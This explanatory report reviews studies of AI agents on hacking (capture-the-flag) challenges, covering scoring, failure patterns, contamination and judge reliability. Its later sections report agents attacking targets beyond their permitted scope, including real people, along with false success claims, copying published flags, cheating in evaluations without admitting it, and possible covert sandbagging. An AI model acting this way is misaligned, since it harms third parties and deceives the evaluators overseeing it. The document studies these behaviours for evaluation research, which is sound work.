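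Al-Kaswan and colleagues turned the published solution to each challenge into a series of checkpoints, such as identifying a service or recovering a password. An agent passes a checkpoint by getting that result, whichever tool it uses, and its score is the share of checkpoints it passes. Here is an invented run on a machine with eight checkpoints, using DeepRed's limit of 60 steps:

| Checkpoint | Passed at step |
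|---|---|
| Identify the services on the machine | 2 |
| Find an unlisted web page | 7 |
| Recover a user's password | 15 |
| Log in as that user | 17 |
| Notice a program with too many permissions | – |
| Work out what the program makes possible | – |
| Gain full control | – |
| Read the flag | – |

The run scores 50%. The agent made all its progress in the first 17 steps and spent the other 43 without reaching the fifth checkpoint, so a researcher can look for the cause in those later steps. If the agent spent them searching for the flag as an ordinary user, it never realised that it needed more access. If it listed the program and moved on, it saw the program but didn't recognise why it mattered.

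The score doesn't show how much work was left. If reaching the fifth checkpoint would have led to the last three within minutes, the agent needed only one more idea to capture the flag.

Marking transcripts by hand is slow, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one model summarise each transcript and another mark the checkpoints. They compared the results with human marks on 60 transcripts, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with the human markers was 0.72 for the best pair of models, compared with 0.78 among the human markers themselves. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the marking.

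The tests, published in April 2026, covered ten models, with three runs at each challenge. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, averaging 35%. Four models scored between 20% and 22%, and the weakest scored 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten machines, so counting flags would have given every model a score of zero.

These results are weak evidence of what the best agents of the time could do. To control costs, Al-Kaswan and colleagues left out any model priced above $10 per million output tokens. In the same month, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in some of its attempts. The best DeepRed model used an average of 57 of its 60 steps, so the step limit may also have held it back.

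Average scores ranged from 25% on the easiest machine to 10% on the hardest. Al-Kaswan and colleagues think agents do well when a challenge follows the common pattern of breaking in through a website and then gaining control, and worse when the clues are in unusual places or the agents have to change their plan late in the attempt.

The easiest and hardest machines fit this explanation, but those in between fit it less well. HelpDesk and Nexus follow the common pattern, yet agents scored about 15% on each, slightly less than on Todd, one of the paper's examples of an unusual challenge. The explanation is plausible but not established, because there are only ten machines and these differences in score are small.

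### Where reverse-engineering attempts stop

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (*Reveree*, September 2026) ran nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, 27 from PicoCTF and 61 from the harder NYU CTF set. The models ranged from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 and from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4. All used the same harness and had one attempt at each challenge, normally with a $3 budget.

Reveree divides the work into eight stages. The agent identifies the file, maps its contents, follows its logic, spots the central method and names it. It then works out what a correct input must look like, writes a program to find one, and submits the flag. Fixed rules check the mechanical stages. A model judges the stages that need understanding, without seeing whether the run succeeded, and must quote evidence from the transcript. A human expert agreed with 53 of 60 judgements by the model.

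Claude Opus 4.7 solved 62% of the challenges, the most of any model, and GPT-5.3 Codex solved 45%, the fewest. But Codex reached more of the stages on average than any other model. In the transcripts they read, Benkraouda and colleagues found that Codex used the tools well but often failed to turn the results into a flag.

#### What the prompt changed

Four of the models tried the challenges with different general instructions. On PicoCTF this hardly mattered, with averages less than 3 points apart. These are the solve rates on the NYU challenges:

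| Model | Standard prompt | List known facts and open questions | Reason before each action | Reflect after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 34% | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 27% | 46% | 37% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 28% | 31% | 36% | 32% |

Reasoning before each action improved all four models' scores, from 2 points for Opus 4.7 (one more challenge solved) to 12 points for GPT-5.4 (seven more). Each agent had only one attempt, so chance could explain some of these gains, though it is less likely to explain why the same prompt helped all four models. Keeping a list of facts helped two models and hurt the other two.

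#### How failed runs ended

Benkraouda and colleagues recorded how each of the 852 failed runs ended:

| Ending | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Spent the money budget | 50% |
| Gave up | 25% |
| Reached the limit on planning rounds | 19% |
| Tool error | 4% |
| Killed or timed out | 2% |

How a run ends doesn't always show why it failed, since an agent that misunderstands a program in its first minute may still spend its whole budget. The stages it completed give a better idea of what went wrong. On the NYU challenges, 54% of both successful and failed runs followed the program's logic. But 76% of successful runs spotted the central method, compared with 46% of failed ones, and 49% worked out what a correct input must look like, compared with 19%.

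On PicoCTF, by contrast, failed runs reached more stages than successful ones. Many of its challenges have shortcuts, so an agent can get the flag without analysing the whole program. Reaching more stages therefore doesn't always mean the attempt was better.

Benkraouda and colleagues then tried to rescue failed runs. When they raised the budget from $3 to $5, Opus 4.7 solved 4 of the 28 challenges on which it had run out of money, and GPT-5 solved 3 of 29. When told to persist, Codex succeeded in 10% to 15% of the runs it had abandoned. They conclude that the models lacked the ability to solve the rest and that more resources would not help much.

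The budget test is too small to support that conclusion. Going from $3 to $5 is only about three-quarters of a doubling. Opus 4.7's four extra solves raise its overall success rate by about 5 percentage points, close to the 5.4 or so points that each doubling of the token budget adds in AISI's illustration. A $50 budget might produce many more solves. However, some of the runs that succeeded at $5 may have done so only because the agent got a second attempt.

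#### Memory or analysis

The solutions to these challenges are public, so models may have seen them in training. Benkraouda and colleagues tested for this by giving the models only a challenge's description, without files, and asking for the flag. Opus 4.7 produced 2 of the 27 PicoCTF flags exactly, which is hard to explain except by memory. It also matched at least four characters in a row for about a quarter of the flags, but that is weaker evidence because a model might guess a word. On the NYU challenges, no model produced an exact flag.

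Benkraouda and colleagues also renamed or reworded challenges that a model had already solved, which should lower the score of a model that relied on recognising them. On PicoCTF, the models lost at most 5 points. On the NYU challenges, Opus 4.7 lost 8 points under either change, while GPT-5 lost 30 after the renaming and 25 after the rewording. The models still solved most of the altered challenges, so the researchers conclude that the models combine memory with real analysis.

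That is probably right, but the larger drops are poor evidence of memory because they came on the set where the models could recall almost no flags. A model might remember a solution's method without its flag, but chance is a simpler explanation, since a challenge entered this test only if the model had solved it once. A model that solves a challenge three times in four will fail a quarter of reruns even when nothing has changed, and the harder NYU set probably has more challenges that models solve only some of the time. Rerunning the original versions would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

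### Six recurring failures

Most studies of transcripts find the same few mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers published between 2023 and 2026 on agents of all kinds, found several of them. Much of that evidence is now old. For example, the paper includes an estimate that the best models succeed less than 10% of the time on tasks that take a person over four hours. By the time the paper appeared in July 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all of AISI's eight-hour security tasks on every attempt.

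*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compares an older and a newer system more directly, on three practice machines. The older system used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, with a person who only relayed its commands. The newer one ran Claude Opus 4.8 autonomously. Kimi K2.5 solved the easiest machine every time but stalled in all three trials on the others, after 7 to 9 of the 14 steps. Opus 4.8 completed every step in every trial. The model and the harness changed together, and the machines have public solutions, so the comparison can't show what caused the improvement.

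Some failures come from the agent's environment. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), agents recognised every challenge in one group of web puzzles but couldn't finish them because they had no working browser. The failures below are mistakes an agent could have avoided with the tools it had.

#### Holding to a wrong first idea

Kimi K2.5 persisted with a mistaken idea in all three of its stalled trials. In one, it mistook the contents of a decoy file for a password and spent about ten rounds trying to log in. OpenAI's o3 made the same kind of mistake in the PuzzleWorld puzzles. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) classified 200 failed attempts from five systems. Some agents pursued one line of attack in depth before exploring the target properly, and so missed easier ones.

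Newer models are better at dropping a bad idea when they get evidence against it from the environment. In one of Lovelace and colleagues' trials, Opus 4.8 tried one way to gain control of the machine, found that it didn't work, and succeeded with another. GPT-6 Astra also tested and revised its ideas on AISI's Zero Energy range. Agents still stick with bad ideas on puzzles without feedback, such as the picture puzzles in Visual Cipher Bench, where they often submitted a rule that fitted only some of the examples.

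#### Repeating failed steps

In DeepRed, most of the progress came in the first 20 steps. After that, some agents kept repeating commands that had failed, and others started over several times. Repeated commands were also one of the clearest differences between failed and successful runs in Reveree, though this may partly be because failed runs last longer. On the NYU challenges, the median failed run took 12.2 minutes and the median successful run took 1.9.

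*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes agents that failed after repeatedly retrying a step with only superficial changes. Some runs, including ones with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, spent tens of minutes and around 100,000 tokens on a single task and still failed.

Exact repetition seems to have become rare in newer systems. Lovelace and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 never set itself the same exploration task twice, and neither did Claude Opus 5 on a longer machine. Opus 5 returned to the same two services 20 to 25 times per run, but each time with a different question and after recording something new.

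#### Losing track of earlier findings

The DeepRed agents rarely saved their results, even though their files persisted throughout a run, so they often repeated work. In some of the 200 failed attempts, agents found a password early on but no longer had it when they needed it. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents in which success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task appeared within a much longer history.

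Lovelace and colleagues gave both of their systems notes on what they had already explored, but the notes didn't improve either system's results. They tested the older system only on the easiest machine, where writing the notes nearly tripled its thinking time per round. With notes, the newer system made fewer planning decisions on one machine, averaging 6.3 instead of 9.0. But it hadn't been repeating work without the notes either, so better memory is unlikely to explain the difference.

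The newer harness probably explains part of this. It stores every observation in a database and shows the model a selection at each decision, so the model doesn't need to remember everything itself. GPT-6 Astra has also kept going for much longer. OpenAI reports that it worked on a widely used browser for 29 hours before it succeeded, with experts supervising but giving no advice. The version it first succeeded against lacked some of the usual protections, and the official release took another 12 hours. The model is unlikely to have managed this if it kept losing its findings.

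#### Stopping early

Older models often gave up after a few setbacks. When *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on investigating security incidents, GPT-4o abandoned 25.8% of the questions, typically after four or five failed attempts. GPT-5 failed only 19.3% of the questions, counting failures of every kind.

The trend isn't uniform, however. In Reveree, giving up accounted for 2% of GPT-5's failures, 24% of the newer GPT-5.4's, and 98% of GPT-5.3 Codex's. Stopping early isn't always a mistake. Most of the runs Codex abandoned failed again when Benkraouda and colleagues told it to persist. Codex solved the fewest challenges, but it cost only $0.86 per solve, while every other model cost more than $2.

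Stopping early no longer seems to be a serious limit for the strongest models. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra often worked for more than a day without giving up.

#### Running out of budget

*CTFusion* (2026) covers 2,866 failed attempts at the NYU challenges. About 45% ended at the cost limit and 24% ended when the agent gave up, similar to the shares in Reveree. This agreement is less informative because the studies overlap. Both used NYU challenges, and one of the two harnesses in CTFusion was the one in Reveree. In CTFusion, agents also ran out of ideas more often on problems from final rounds than on problems from qualifiers.

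Opus 5, a newer model, made three attempts at the longer machine and used all 60 of its planning decisions each time without getting in. It divided the work into more and more small investigations. In two attempts, the final record contained no effort to exploit anything it had found, and in the third it tried four times without success. Unlike Kimi K2.5, which had committed to bad ideas, it seldom committed to any. Lovelace and colleagues think planning now limits agents more than memory does, which fits these runs, though three attempts on one machine are very little evidence.

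Newer models get more from each token. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench with about a quarter of the output tokens. But the share of failures caused by running out of time, money or steps could rise even as models improve, because an agent that never gives up and never submits a wrong answer can fail in no other way.

#### Claiming a false success

In one run described in *Autonomous Adversary*, an agent carried on as if it had gained privileged access, although the model judging its progress had marked that step as incomplete. The old password it tried on a new machine didn't work, and the run ended short of its goal. The nonexistent flaws in Wiz Research and Irregular's tests and the invented flags at RITSEC were also false successes. Even a correct flag doesn't prove that an agent carried out the intended attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026)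 describes runs that produced one without doing so.

False claims by agents have become less common but still occur. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol roughly three times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to misrepresent its own capabilities. However, GPT-6 Astra submitted some wrong answers on SRE-Bench. A false claim does more damage in the middle of an attempt, because the agent may base its later steps on it.

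### Acting outside the permitted targets

An agent that keeps looking for a way to finish a task may go beyond the systems it has permission to attack. In one DeepRed run, a fault left an agent running outside its test machine, and it probed other systems until the researchers stopped it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case from July 2026, when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Some of the actions were aimed at real people, but AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Setup errors had led the agents to treat some tasks as impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs without that problem. OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues,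 September 2026) reports simulations of hard challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. GPT-6 Astra took the most severe kind of action in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. On ten scenarios chosen because they often provoked such behaviour, adding one sentence that ruled out every unlisted target reduced it from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because the scenarios were meant to provoke the behaviour, OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that it was in a simulation. According to Socket, OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order, with GPT-5.6 Sol going beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never doing so. The two sets of tests used different situations, and a model's good behaviour in one situation is weak evidence of how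 it will behave in another.

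## Whether a captured flag proves the skill it was meant to test

A correct flag usually means that the agent carried out a real attack. Researchers traced 1,056 captured flags to their sources and found an executed attack behind 73% of them and no adequate support for 16%. Even when every flag is genuine, a score can mislead because it depends on what the agent received at the start, how many tries it had and whether it had seen the challenge before.

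### How six models got their flags

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues gave six models 240 challenges from four public sets: Cybench, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and a collection from Hack The Box. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each attempt had a $3 cap, and the models found the flag in about three-quarters of attempts.

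Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then went through the transcripts. For each run, they looked for the first step that really attacked the target. If that step came before the flag first appeared, the flag counted as the result of an attack. These are the results under Claude's judgements, with some of the counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Where the flag came from | Flags | Share |
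|---|---|---|
| An executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| The agent's own reasoning, confirmed by people | 115 | 10.9% |
| An exposed flag, with no attack shown | 151 | 14.3% |
| Memory or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| A leak, a guess or an unclear source | 3 | 0.3% |

An agent that deciphers a short message in its reasoning has solved the puzzle, even if it executed nothing. The share of properly earned flags is therefore probably closer to 84% than to 73%.

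The exposed flags are harder to interpret. They turned up in the challenge's files or output before the agent had attacked anything, but on a beginner's challenge, finding such a flag may be what the designer wanted. Milner and colleagues had no reference solutions, so they could check whether an agent demonstrated an attack but not whether it took the designer's route. The share of flags that agents got by the intended route remains unknown.

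The share of unsupported flags ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. Broken test environments may explain some of the Cybench figure. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it. In an InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it needed, wrote that the challenge was well known, and produced the flag from memory. Both runs would count as successes on an ordinary scoreboard.

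Counting only executed attacks lowers the six models' scores by 17 to 23 percentage points and changes their ranking somewhat. Deleting bad challenges isn't enough to fix this. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40% were solved both by executed attacks and by other routes, and only five exposed the flag to all six models. Searching the transcripts for suspicious commands doesn't work either. A simple keyword detector flagged 28% of the solutions backed by an executed attack and 29% of those that weren't, because the same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another.

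### Using a different flaw

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, could check more directly how an agent reached the flag because they specified which flaw it had to use. They gave agents 898 known flaws in real software, each with an input that triggers it, and two hours to turn each flaw into a working attack. An agent succeeded only if it captured the flag and a judge confirmed that it had used the supplied flaw.

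Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, but only 120 through the intended flaw. Mythos Preview therefore leads by 8% in total flags and by 31% in flags captured through the intended flaw.

Most of the other flags came from agents that noticed a nearby, more useful flaw while studying the one they were given. Sometimes an agent decided the given flaw was useless and searched the program for another. Using a different flaw is hardly cheating, and it may take more skill than the assigned task. But Wang and colleagues point out that agents may already know about flaws in old versions of software, so they could have recalled some of these flaws instead of discovering them.

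A company assessing how dangerous a particular flaw is needs the smaller count, but someone assessing whether the agent can break into the program needs the larger one.

### How far to trust the judges

Milner and colleagues had security researchers re-judge 92 cases without seeing the models' verdicts. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place (consistent with 72 of 77 cases) and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had (consistent with 13 of 15).

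If the same error rates applied to all the flags, about 50 of the 770 supposed attacks would not be attacks, and about 20 of the 151 exposed flags would be genuine. The share with an executed attack would fall only from 73% to 70%, so the main result is fairly robust. The figures for individual sets are less robust, because agreement on 13 of 15 flags is consistent with a true rate as low as about 60%.

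The judges also gave the reconstructed transcripts an average of 98.3 out of 100 for accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the human check because models were grading models' work.

Judging was easier in ExploitGym because the judge models had a specific flaw to look for. GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on all 58 labelled runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 56. Both times it erred, Opus 4.6 credited an attack on an unrelated flaw. It was the only judge for the Mythos Preview runs, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

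### Contamination and looking up the answer

Training data can contaminate a test without including an exact copy of it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists paraphrases, translations and solution write-ups among the possible sources. Old CTF challenges are especially exposed because players often publish their solutions.

Looking up a solution during the test is a separate problem, according to CAISI. An agent can do this even when the challenge is newer than the model, as soon as somebody posts a solution. In CAISI's Cybench runs, GPT-5 successfully looked up solutions three times and o3 did so once. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left a flag in a configuration file that agents could open. Cutting off internet access prevents lookups, but it doesn't fix contamination or remove a flag left inside the environment.

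Testers have several ways to detect or avoid contamination:

- Withhold the files and ask for the flag, or alter a challenge that the model has solved, as the Reveree researchers did.
- Hide a canary string, which is a unique random marker, in the test's files. A model that can reproduce the marker has probably trained on them. This misses write-ups that don't contain the marker.
- Leave out challenges with many public solutions. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) mentions one benchmark that excludes Hack The Box for this reason.
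- Use new or private challenges.

*CTFusion* tried the last approach by entering agents in five live contests in 2025. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of the older ones in the NYU CTF set. Contamination could explain the gap, but the live contests may also have been harder. The researchers also told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the old challenges, and solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This suggests contamination, though the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

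The effect of web access is clearer. Adding a search tool to one of the agents raised its score on the old challenges from 12.6% to 24.1%. Those percentages are consistent with 68 and 130 solves in 540 attempts. In the transcripts, the researchers found 71 cases of agents using published solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag itself. Copying could account for the whole gain of 62 solves. These were old models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and newer ones are better at finding things.

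Newer models still try prohibited shortcuts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked did so in some of its cyber tests. The rates were 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

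These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its results. Asking the models whether they cheated would not be an adequate substitute, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### 100% and 39% on ExploitBench

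*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It then tries to work up through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to making the program run code the agent chooses.

In the original test in May 2026, Mythos Preview reached the top on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached it on none in the standard harness and on one in Codex. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 100.0% for the new model and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had also built a version of the test from 20 V8 flaws published between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. On those, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

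Memory probably explains part of the gap. OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the 100%. In its example, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then reached the top of the ladder using a different published flaw that it recalled.

Lee and Brumley's grader guards against memorised answers by changing the memory layout in every round, which defeated 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses. OpenAI's example is good evidence that the test also needs a judge to check which flaw the agent used, because the grader doesn't detect when an agent uses a different flaw that it remembers. Lee and Brumley had argued that their test, unlike ExploitGym, didn't need a judge for this.

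The two versions also differ in difficulty. ExploitBench runs V8 on its own, while the newer version also includes official releases of Chrome. OpenAI says some of the new flaws may not allow the required attack, so the highest possible score could be well below 100%.

The scoring may differ too. On the original set, OpenAI gave full credit if any of five attempts reached the top, so 100% means that GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on every flaw. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the 39.0%. That would be 7.8 of the 20 flaws, which isn't a whole number, but it would also be 78 successes out of 200, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% would be 11 out of 200. The new figures therefore look like averages over many attempts.

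If so, the difference in scoring could have a large effect. An agent with a 39% chance of success on every flaw would succeed at least once in five independent tries about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61^5). The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are much harder than others and a few may be impossible. Still, an unknown part of the drop from 100% to 39% may come from the scoring rather than from memory or difficulty.

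A 300-turn limit held GPT-5.6 Sol back to 5.5%, and it scored 11.5% with fewer limits. GPT-6 Astra's score on the new flaws is therefore closer to 3.4 times Sol's than to 7 times.

Scoring both sets by the same rule, on the same kind of target, would show how much of the gap could be due to memory and difficulty. Until then, 39% is the better guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do with a newly published flaw. During those runs, the model also found and used two unreported flaws.

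### Why a score may be too low

Small budgets are a common reason that scores understate a model's skill. On ExploitGym, the two best models ran out of time on 24% and 36% of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding new solutions, while Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 solutions within the first half hour. A short limit therefore understates the skill of stronger models more than that of weaker ones.

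A harness that suits one model may not suit another. Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to their harness, such as a prompt to submit partial work. GPT-5.5 then reached the middle of the ladder on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures rose. Testing with only one of the harnesses could therefore mislead readers about which model was better.

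Refusals can reduce a score to zero. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks even with its safety filters off. With the normal filters on, GPT-5.5 solved no tasks, and in 88% of its attempts the filters blocked it before it took any action. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found both refusals and faulty tools. A model might also underperform deliberately, and OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch GPT-6 Astra doing so covertly.

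### Why a score may be too high

Leaked solutions and shortcuts raise scores, but a score earned without them can also overstate an agent's ability if the test provides part of the solution. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both give the agent the flaw to exploit, so neither measures the ability to find one. Some of the patches in ExploitBench even include a small program that triggers the flaw.

Testers may also switch off defences that real software has. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful ExploitGym attacks with standard protections on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Most of the attacks evidently depended on the weaker settings, though the models might have solved a few other challenges with protections on, because the reruns covered only earlier successes.

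Reporting the best of several tries raises scores by a smaller but still noticeable amount. Mythos Preview's 18 successes on ExploitBench count every flaw for which at least one of three attempts worked. Typically two of the three worked, so a single attempt at each flaw would probably have given a total closer to 12.

### A checklist, and one headline

Suppose a company announces that its "AI agent solves 95% of expert hacking challenges". Here are the questions to ask, with the answers that an invented technical report might give:

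| Question | Answer in the report |
|---|---|
| What counts as solving a challenge? | At least one flag in ten tries, on 38 of 40 challenges |
| How often does a single try succeed? | 232 of 400 tries |
| Are solutions public, and could the agent look them up? | All are public, and the agent had internet access |
| Who read the transcripts? | A model read all of them, and people checked every suspicious one |
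| What did they find? | 32 flags came from published solutions |
| Did the agent know where the flaw was? | No |
| Which harness, budget and safeguards? | The company's own harness, $50 per try, safeguards off |
| Did anyone help during the run? | No |
| Is there a result on new challenges? | 35 of 100 tries, on ten new challenges |

The 95% is accurate, but a single try succeeds only 58% of the time. Counting the 32 copied flags as failures lowers that to 50%. This is slightly harsh, since the agent might have solved some of those challenges without copying the flag. Excluding those 32 tries gives 200 successes in 368 tries, or 54%.

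The estimate falls again, to 35%, on the new challenges, but there are only ten of them and they may simply be harder than the old ones. With a generous budget and no safeguards, the agent succeeds in about half of its tries at old challenges and perhaps a third at new ones. That is still impressive for an agent working without hints or human help.

CAISI warns that spot checks can easily miss rare cheating, and encourages testers to report how they reviewed their runs. If the invented company had read only 20 of its 400 transcripts, it would have had about an 18% chance of missing all 32 copied flags.

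### Contest skill and professional work

Include Security argued in spring 2026 that success in contests doesn't carry over easily to penetration testing, in which clients pay specialists to look for weaknesses in their systems. It gave five reasons. A contest has one goal, while a client wants to know about every serious weakness. Contestants know they have succeeded when they get the flag, but a flaw that a tester suspects may be behavior the client intended. Contest programs are small. Professionals must also explain how serious each finding is and stay within the agreed targets. Include Security sells penetration testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

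Results on real software have since weakened the argument about size and open-ended search. GPT-6 Astra solved more than a third of the FrontierCyber challenges without being told where to look, and both Astra models got through Zero Energy without guidance. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra also took control of a protected operating system within 12 hours through a previously unreported flaw. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, nearly all of which rely on previously unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Skill at finding and exploiting flaws evidently carries over to real products, though GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges.

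These tests still gave the agent a definite goal and a way to confirm success. Include Security noticed that earlier discoveries by AI also often came after somebody had narrowed the problem until it resembled a CTF challenge. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent can judge a doubtful finding or explain its importance to a client. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests are evidence against relying on an unsupervised agent to stay within the agreed targets.

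*From Controlled to the Wild* proposes a test closer to professional work, in which agents examine complex systems and earn credit for confirmed flaws. Such a test should also count false reports against the agent. If an agent reports 20 flaws and 5 are real, a contest would award it five flags and ignore the rest, but a client would have to pay someone to investigate all 20.
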